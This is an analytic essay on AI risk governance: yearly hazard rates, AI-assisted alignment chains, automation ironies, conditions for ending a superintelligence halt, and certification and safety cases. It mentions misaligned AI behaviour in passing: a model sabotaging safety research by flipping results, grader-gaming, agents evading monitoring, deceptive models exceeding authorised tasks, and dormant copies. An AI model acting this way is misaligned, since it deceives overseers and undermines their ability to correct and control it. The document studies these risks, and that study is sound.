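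A few days later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Two of his reasons concern iteration. He doubts that companies' risk assessment is good enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Even if a company did notice and held a model back, someone might steal the model or the techniques for building it. Slowing down would then be very damaging, so people would be unable to act on the warning.

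These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't all cover the same thing. Dalrymple estimated the chance of extinction, Greenblatt assumed an unusually serious effort, and Christiano assumed in his coin-flip estimate that nobody slows down. Even so, Christiano and Garriga-Alonso can hardly both be right about how many attempts people will get.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

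Suppose people manage AI so well that the chance of a final failure is only 1 per cent a year, and they keep it there indefinitely. This chance, given that no failure has happened yet, is the *hazard rate*. The chance of getting through n years is

0.99ⁿ

which is 37 per cent for a century and approaches zero as n grows. No single year's work need be any worse than the last. The risks simply add up.

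Now suppose the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year for the first ten years, 0.5 per cent for the next ten, and goes on halving every decade. The chance of never failing is

0.99¹⁰ × 0.995¹⁰ × 0.9975¹⁰ × … ≈ 0.82

When the yearly risks are small, the chance of survival is roughly e^(−H), where H is the sum of all the yearly hazard rates. A constant rate makes H grow without limit. With the halving rate,

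H = 10 × (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + …) = 0.2

and e^(−0.2) is about 0.82. People can have a chance of surviving for ever only if the risks of all future years add up to a finite number.

It is not enough for the hazard rate to fall, since it can fall too slowly. If it is 1 per cent in the first year, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, it gets as close to zero as anyone could want, but the sum still has no limit:

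| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of surviving 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.01%, constant | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 97% | 95% | 93% | 0 |

The last column matters less than it seems to. With the hazard rate in the bottom row, humanity would still have an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million years, and most people would presumably accept that. This is another reason not to insist on what Carlsmith calls permanent safety. In practice, people need the total risk to be small over whatever period they care about.

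The early years matter a great deal. An even chance of failure over three years equals a constant risk of about 21 per cent a year. If the annual risk began at 20 per cent and halved every year, the chance of never failing would be about 65 per cent. If it halved only once a decade, that chance would be about 1 per cent.

Vigilance alone can keep a hazard rate steady, but it cannot easily keep lowering it, because last year's vigilance does not make anyone safer this year. To lower the rate and keep it low, people need something that lasts, such as a better design, a theory that lets them predict how a new model will behave, or a treaty that countries keep. Schulman was right that reliability isn't bankable, but some of the things that make it easier to achieve do last. Continual adjustment can therefore be enough only if some of the work leaves permanent results. Developers also raise the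 hazard rate by building more capable models. If this doubles the rate every year and safety research halves it, the rate stays the same.

The sums count only failures that nobody can recover from, so people can also improve their chances by making more failures recoverable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Suppose a loss of control has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. If people can recover from nine in ten, the annual chance of a final failure falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of getting through a century without one rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

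Gruetzemacher wants engineers to turn "impossible" cases into "extremely costly" ones. For example, power stations could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and robots could have hardware that blocks commands without cryptographic authorisation. He argues that these measures don't require outsmarting a superintelligence, because they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get round.

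This seems well worth doing, though it will not stop an AI from persuading the person at the switch. The remedy could also do terrible harm. In the worst cases Gruetzemacher describes, governments would cut off power and stop production, and could not safely restore either until they had eliminated the threat. If copies of the AI were lying dormant on devices around the world, restoring power might reactivate them.

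### Letting an AI do the adjusting

If people cannot keep up with the adjustments, perhaps an AI could make them. A commenter on Sharpe's post asks why a machine that was generally good at managing, maintaining and negotiating should not count as the solution to a problem that needs all three. This is a good reply to the charge of a category error, since a thermostat can solve a house's heating problem even though it has to keep switching the boiler on. The commenter adds that such a system would have to "win" against other systems, including people, and concedes that many people would not want anyone to build it.

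Carlsmith hopes for something less domineering. He most wants superintelligent AI to help with the arrival of advanced AI, including by making the next generation safe, dealing with reckless developers and improving cooperation between governments. He would value this help so much that he sees a case for aiming first at AIs that fall short of superintelligence but could still radically improve safety.

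Leike's aim is similar. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says researchers need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. They do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. Since the model's abilities would be roughly human, they could still read and understand its work.

In a recorded debate, *Will we get alignment by default?*, Garriga-Alonso extends this into a chain, arguing that each generation of AI can help align the next until people safely reach superintelligence. Elsewhere he adds that a new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the older model can shape the new one's values early on.

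A chain like this might lose some alignment at every step. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its alignment intact, the chance that it survives fifty generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. The plan works much better if later generations correct earlier mistakes instead of just copying them.

Christiano gave a reason in 2017 to think they might. He suggested that corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that AIs that start out roughly corrigible would become more so over successive versions. An AI that is slightly wrong about what its overseers want, but does want to help them, would know they would like it to be easier to correct. It would therefore point out its own flaws and help them build a better successor. Each successor would be closer to what they want and even more eager to help.

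As a toy example, let e be a model's distance from perfect corrigibility, and suppose the next model's distance is e²/0.2. If the first model is at 0.1, its successors are at 0.05, 0.0125 and 0.0008. If the first is at 0.3, its successors are at 0.45 and 1.01. The edge of the basin is at 0.2. A developer whose first model was inside the basin would not have to get that model exactly right, and the hazard rate would then fall in a way that can add up to a finite total.

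But nobody knows how to measure e, or how wide the real basin is. Garriga-Alonso expects models to be corrigible if developers ask for this during training, and in *Alignment will happen by default; what's next?* he invites Anthropic to check. He also believes Claude 3 Opus, which has resisted attempts to make it harmful, would not resist correction towards something good. That is an attractive trait, but it isn't quite corrigibility, because the model would be deciding which corrections are good. If its idea of goodness were slightly wrong, it might resist the correction it needed.

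Some small errors could also grow. A model that prioritized satisfying its grader, as the later versions of o3 seemed to, might help build a successor that was even better at getting high scores.

People therefore need a good reason to trust the first maintainer before they hand over the maintenance. Hubinger made this point in a reply to Garriga-Alonso. He agreed that no single new model is likely to be capable of taking over the world directly. But a misaligned model would not need to, because people will probably use it to design its successor, which it could align with itself. It might do this by quietly sabotaging safety research, for instance by flipping the sign of some experimental results. He still called the chain the main hope and thought it had a reasonable chance of working.

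Garriga-Alonso thinks an older model would have plenty of time to examine a suspect one, and that sabotage would show up in its written reasoning. He also cites a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable AI assistant. Together they answered hard questions better than either did alone. That is encouraging, but the people and the assistant had different strengths. In one task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that took at least fifteen to read, while the assistant could read all of it. The people were better at spotting when a passage did not support the assistant's answer, but people may have no such advantage over a superintelligence.

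A comment under Leike's post also argues that if copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody independent will object. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and enjoy pointing out each other's. People can't simply check the difficult judgements either, because a researcher makes dozens of small ones when writing a program or choosing what to plot.

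### People who have forgotten how

Engineers usually plan for an untrustworthy machine by keeping a person on hand to take over. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this often works badly. In the chemical plants, power stations and aircraft she wrote about, designers had automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the machine and step in when it failed.

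Skills fade when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be no better than a beginner. Yet the operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. An operator who has only been watching also lacks the detailed picture of the process that comes from running it by hand, and has to build that picture during the emergency.

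Watching is hard too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Asking operators to write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control.

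Bainbridge's most serious objection applies especially to AI. Designers automate a decision because the machine makes it better or faster than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is deciding correctly. She calls this "an impossible task", since if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see how it could be good enough to approve it.

She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Alignment research may be heading the same way. Leike reports that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the transcript reading (transcripts are the records of what models have said and done). Somebody who joins the team next year may never learn to read a long transcript without help. In an informal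 poll, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up between 10 and 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. Those staff would have been among the people best able to take over if the assistants proved untrustworthy.

Automation can still be worthwhile. Flying has become much safer while autopilots have taken over most of the work. But in 2009 the speed sensors of an Air France jet iced up over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at that height, put it into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Airlines changed their training afterwards. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* likewise finds that technology has become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies persist. It relies on published cases, so it cannot establish how common they are.

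Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator, though a simulator cannot produce a fault that nobody has thought of. She also suggested that if people have to follow a machine's decisions in detail, it should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. An AI company could similarly have researchers regularly read transcripts unaided, and refuse to use a maintainer whose reasoning they could not understand, though both would slow the company down. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

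Bainbridge did not think a person could help with failures that develop within seconds. A reactor needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the reactor. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach gives people better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to work out the rest while they are rapidly becoming more powerful. Under Bainbridge's rule, nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

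## What could a developer or a government properly declare?

A rule against building superintelligence *yet* needs a way to tell when it no longer applies. If the rule lapses once alignment is solved, somebody has to announce that alignment is solved. Companies will then resume work based on that announcement, so its exact wording is important.

### When would a halt end?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants all AI work halted "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". This wording doesn't specify who would decide that or on what evidence. A company whose new model had passed every test might think the condition met, since "solved" can refer to a single model, a method or the state of the world. MIRI would presumably disagree, but nothing in its wording rules out the company's reading. Elsewhere MIRI calls for a moratorium on superintelligence alone,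 "for as long as necessary", which leaves open what the moratorium would be necessary for.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more precise. It describes a worldwide halt that lasts until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. The field would make that judgment, and it would need better grounds than general optimism. The paper also calls for countries to build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. If those means still worked after the halt ended, people could change their minds and stop again.

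In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the Statement on Superintelligence, which has a different condition. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that is "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the development "will be done safely and controllably" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

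"Not lifted before" is weaker than "until" because it makes consensus and buy-in necessary but not sufficient for ending the prohibition. "Will be done safely" is more demanding than "can be done safely". Scientists might agree that a careful developer could build superintelligence safely and still expect a careless one to build it first.

Pollsters could measure both conditions, at least roughly. In an American poll published with the statement, 64 per cent of people said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the statement doesn't specify how much consensus or buy-in is enough, who decides when they exist, or what happens if they later disappear.

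Even the signatories read the text differently. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both can sign because the text is a single sentence, but a regulator would have to choose between their readings.

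The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

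So the pause ends when an institution exists, whether or not anyone has made progress on alignment. The judging comes later and happens repeatedly. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, and a scientific board would advise the department. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds that the department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life.

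The ban on superintelligence has no end condition, though Congress could repeal it like any other law. A developer who somehow proved that its superintelligence was perfectly aligned would still be breaking the law, because the ban depends on a system's capabilities, not its inclinations.

The bill also forbids systems with any "precursor characteristic" that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the first of the six listed characteristics is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors themselves say today's models have. If Reason is right, the leading models would still be forbidden after the pause ended. A company might get approval by removing the forbidden capability under the department's supervision. But the list also includes the ability to deceive humans,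 and it is hard to see how a developer could remove that from a model that can still write a good detective story, since the writer has to mislead the reader.

| Proposal | What would end it | Who would judge | On what evidence | Could people reverse the judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's call to halt | A solution to the alignment problem | The call names nobody | The call names none | Only if they keep the means to stop again |
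| Statement on Superintelligence | At least scientific consensus and public buy-in | Scientists and the public, with nobody appointed to decide | Surveys and polls could help, but there is no threshold | The statement doesn't cover this |
| The Act's pause | A fully staffed department with clear rules | The government | Its own appointments and published rules | The department could still refuse later approvals |
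| The Act's ban on superintelligence | No condition | The department would enforce it | A system's capabilities | Congress could repeal it |

The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, shares its aims but opposes a permanent ban by one country. He thinks a pause might be needed, perhaps for years, until people have "much better ideas about regulation and alignment". That standard is much lower than solving alignment, though nobody could say exactly when it had been met.

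### Measures that cannot wait

A solution to alignment may never come, and Großmann worries that people waiting for one will put off measures they already need. AI agents can now produce comments, applications and legal filings so cheaply that they could overwhelm a public office designed for human applicants, even if each filing is lawful and each agent is doing exactly what its user wanted. The office needs a way to cope with them whether or not anybody has solved alignment. Großmann wants continuous monitoring of how AI affects society and regular reviews of which uses to restrict, rather than a one-time certificate.

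A defender of a halt can reply that a halt needs some condition for ending, or it is a permanent ban. A halt also doesn't stop a government from protecting its public offices in the meantime. If anything, it gives officials more time to do so, because the agents are not getting more capable every few months.

Both points seem right. Großmann's worry applies to governments that treat a solution as a substitute for institutions, whereas the Sanders–Casar pause makes an institution a condition for ending the pause. Its weakness is that a department could be fully staffed and still not know how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. An earlier Sanders bill, introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), has the same weakness. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI, but Congress could pass such a law without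 knowing whether it would work.

### A certificate with duties attached

Aviation regulators certify individual designs and aircraft rather than declaring that flying is solved. When a manufacturer designs a new airliner, the regulator examines the design and, if it meets the safety requirements, issues a *type certificate*, which in the United States has no routine expiry date. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which remains valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require.

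The type certificate also gives the manufacturer continuing duties. It must supply maintenance instructions and report certain failures and defects to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of confirming them. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or change how crews operate them. Engineers call this work *continuing airworthiness*.

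The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a certificate that did not hold up. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 by amending a type certificate from 1967. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made it about four times as powerful, and key FAA certification engineers later told investigators they had not known of the change.

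On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond if this happened again. Its analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

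Other countries grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. The FAA let it fly again twenty months later, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and airlines had agreed to train pilots in simulators. The type certificate stayed in force during the grounding, so an aircraft could be certified and still be banned from carrying passengers.

The design had not changed between 2017 and 2018. The certificate had been wrong from the start, and the crash revealed the error, much as the break-ins of 2026 revealed tendencies that some AI models already had. The continuing duties were meant to catch such errors, and did catch this one after the first accident. The FAA had the warning and a numerical estimate of the risk, but it thought the directive would be enough until the software was ready.

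An amended aircraft certificate lets a manufacturer concentrate on what has changed since the previous version, which saves a lot of repeated work. It also encourages everyone to treat a new system as a small change. An AI developer that releases "version 4.2" and reuses most of the safety evidence for 4.1 is taking the same shortcut with less justification, because engineers understand how an aircraft's parts affect each other much better than they understand this for an AI system.

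### Arguments that somebody keeps up to date

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Whoever writes one breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reader can check, such as a calculation or a test. A regulator who disagrees can then point to the step that fails.

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire and explosions on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and the regulator has to accept it. The operator must then revise it when something important changes and review it thoroughly at least every five years, even if nothing seems to have changed.

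A safety case can also miss a fatal hazard. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They therefore looked for documents to support that belief and missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. On the Deepwater Horizon, too, a long clean record had reassured people whose job was to question it.

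Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapt the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), distinguishing four arguments a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is capable of causing one but trustworthy, or that it has been judged safe by AI advisers people have good reason to trust.

These arguments go out of date in different ways. An argument from inability weakens when somebody gives the model a better search tool. An argument from control weakens if the model learns how its monitors work, even if it becomes no more capable. Fine-tuning can damage an argument from trustworthiness without affecting the other two much. A developer that knows which argument it relies on therefore knows which changes to watch for.

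Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers link each claim in a safety case to measurements that update automatically. Suppose a safety case assumes that a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of requests for help with weapons. If the measured rate falls to 99 per cent, the system would mark that claim, and every claim that depends on it, as doubtful. Such a system would have helped the FAA in November 2018 if someone had been willing to act on its warnings.

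### Europe's version

The European Union's AI Act similarly pairs an assessment with later duties. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider usually does this itself. A certificate from an outside body lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and the body can withdraw it sooner.

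The provider must also run a *post-market monitoring* system to collect evidence of how the product performs in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. It must repeat the conformity assessment if it makes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

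These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

The largest general-purpose models come under separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the Sanders–Casar bill. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Nobody knows how to write a test for alignment, and the Act does not require anyone to certify that the model is aligned.

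### What developers announce

Until recently, most public promises to stop development were conditional and left the decision to the company. In September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quoted earlier promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to pause or delay new models if safety fell behind. The senator's office complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

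Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing a Wall Street Journal account that the model showed increased deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out the same month.

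This decision was easier to justify than an announcement that a model *is* aligned. A developer can know from a few clear cases of deception that a model is not aligned enough to release, even if it has no way to establish that another model is, since thousands of honest answers don't show what a model will do next. The public still has to trust the company about where it set the standard and whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the same one.

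After METR and Redwood Research found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An outsider can check this kind of claim more easily than one about a model's character, because a training run either had a monitor attached or did not.

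Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

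The pause on releases ends when the filters are found to be better, while the 14-day wait ends on a set date. Two weeks without an incident would prove very little by themselves, since the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the incident rate of 3/14 a day, or about one every five days. The value of the wait depends on what people do during it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

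Developers make their most direct claims about alignment in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models. In November 2025, Anthropic summed up its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 by calling the model its most robustly aligned so far and, "we suspect, the best-aligned frontier model by any developer". The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, calls the model Anthropic's best-aligned "on essentially every dimension we can measure". It also says the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic has released.

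These statements about Mythos Preview are consistent, and Anthropic explains them by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A skilled guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger, because clients hire skilled guides for harder climbs. A more capable model likewise gets more freedom and more important work, so its rarer mistakes can do more damage.

"Best-aligned" is a ranking, though, and the top-ranked model may still be unsafe for some uses. The ranking alone doesn't show which uses are safe. Anthropic's qualifications, "we suspect" and "we can measure", are honest and important, but headlines tend to leave them out.

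### Rewriting "this model is aligned"

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The developer says that its model, Larch 4.2, is aligned. The retailer's finance director might reasonably ask for something more like this:

| Part of the claim | What the developer and retailer declare |
|---|---|
| Version | Larch 4.2, with weights frozen on 3 November 2026, and the instructions and software in an attached list |
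| Target | Version 7 of the retailer's payments policy: pay only invoices that match an order, never change a supplier's bank details, and never mislead an auditor |
| Conditions of use | One agent, working alone and without internet access, on at most 5,000 invoices a day |
| Evidence | A proof that the payment software blocks any payment above £10,000 unless two employees approve it; a test on 30,000 fraudulent invoices, none of which the agent paid |
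| Monitoring | The retailer holds each payment for 24 hours while a separate program compares it with the order; an employee reads 50 random transcripts a week |
| Events that void the claim | Any change to the weights, instructions or software; a connection to another agent; a new payments policy; a single confirmed breach of the policy |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, unless somebody repeats the tests |

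If no fraudulent invoice got through in 30,000 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate at which they get through is 1 in 10,000. A retailer that receives 20 fraudulent invoices a day would then pay at most about one every 500 days on average, and the proof limits each loss to £10,000 unless two employees approve more. But if the testers wrote 3,000 invoices and had a program reword each one ten times, the bound could be as weak as 1 in 1,000, or one payment every 50 days. The finance director should therefore ask how the test invoices were produced.

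The proof, the test and the monitoring in the claim serve different purposes. The first *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, uses *verification* for showing that a system meets its specification, and *validation* for making sure that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. The proof and the test are verification. Neither shows that version 7 of the policy is any good, so the retailer has to judge that itself. The monitoring is what the paper calls *control*, which means watching a system after it is built and stepping in when necessary.

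This is no longer a claim about alignment. A model that would steal the money if it could might still satisfy every line of it, because the software and the 24-hour hold would stop the theft. The retailer may not mind, but a developer that wants to make a claim about the model itself should report separately how Larch behaves in tests without the payment limit or the hold, and whether it behaves differently when it seems to suspect a test. The retailer could then tell how much it was relying on the model and how much on the limit and the hold.

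People can discover errors in the longer claim. If a fraudulent payment goes through, someone can find out whether the agent broke the policy, the checking program missed it or the testers had never thought of that kind of fraud. The claim also has an expiry date, so it lapses at the end of May if everybody is too busy to renew it, whereas "this model is aligned" would still stand if nobody did anything.

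The declaration cannot list every event that ought to void it. A fraudster who learned about the £10,000 limit might send thirty invoices for £9,900 each. The proof would still be correct and the agent might still be following its instructions, but the retailer could lose £297,000 because nobody had thought to limit the daily total. The declaration is also narrow. A general chatbot has no payments policy, and its developer could not complete the second row of the same table for every use of the model.

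Governments could similarly rewrite the condition for ending a halt. A regulator could permit only the next step, instead of waiting for someone to announce that alignment is solved. For example, it might allow companies to train models up to a stated size for twelve months, using methods that independent researchers had tested on smaller models. It would also name in advance the findings that would reinstate the halt. MIRI would probably say that no such step is safe with present methods. The regulator could accept that and issue no permits, but companies would at least know what evidence might lead it to issue them.

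Such a permit works only if somebody can withdraw it in time. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX after two crashes because the other aircraft were still under people's control. If a system might take that control away, a clause voiding the permit after a serious failure would be useless, so the regulator would have to base its decision on evidence gathered before anyone switched the system on.
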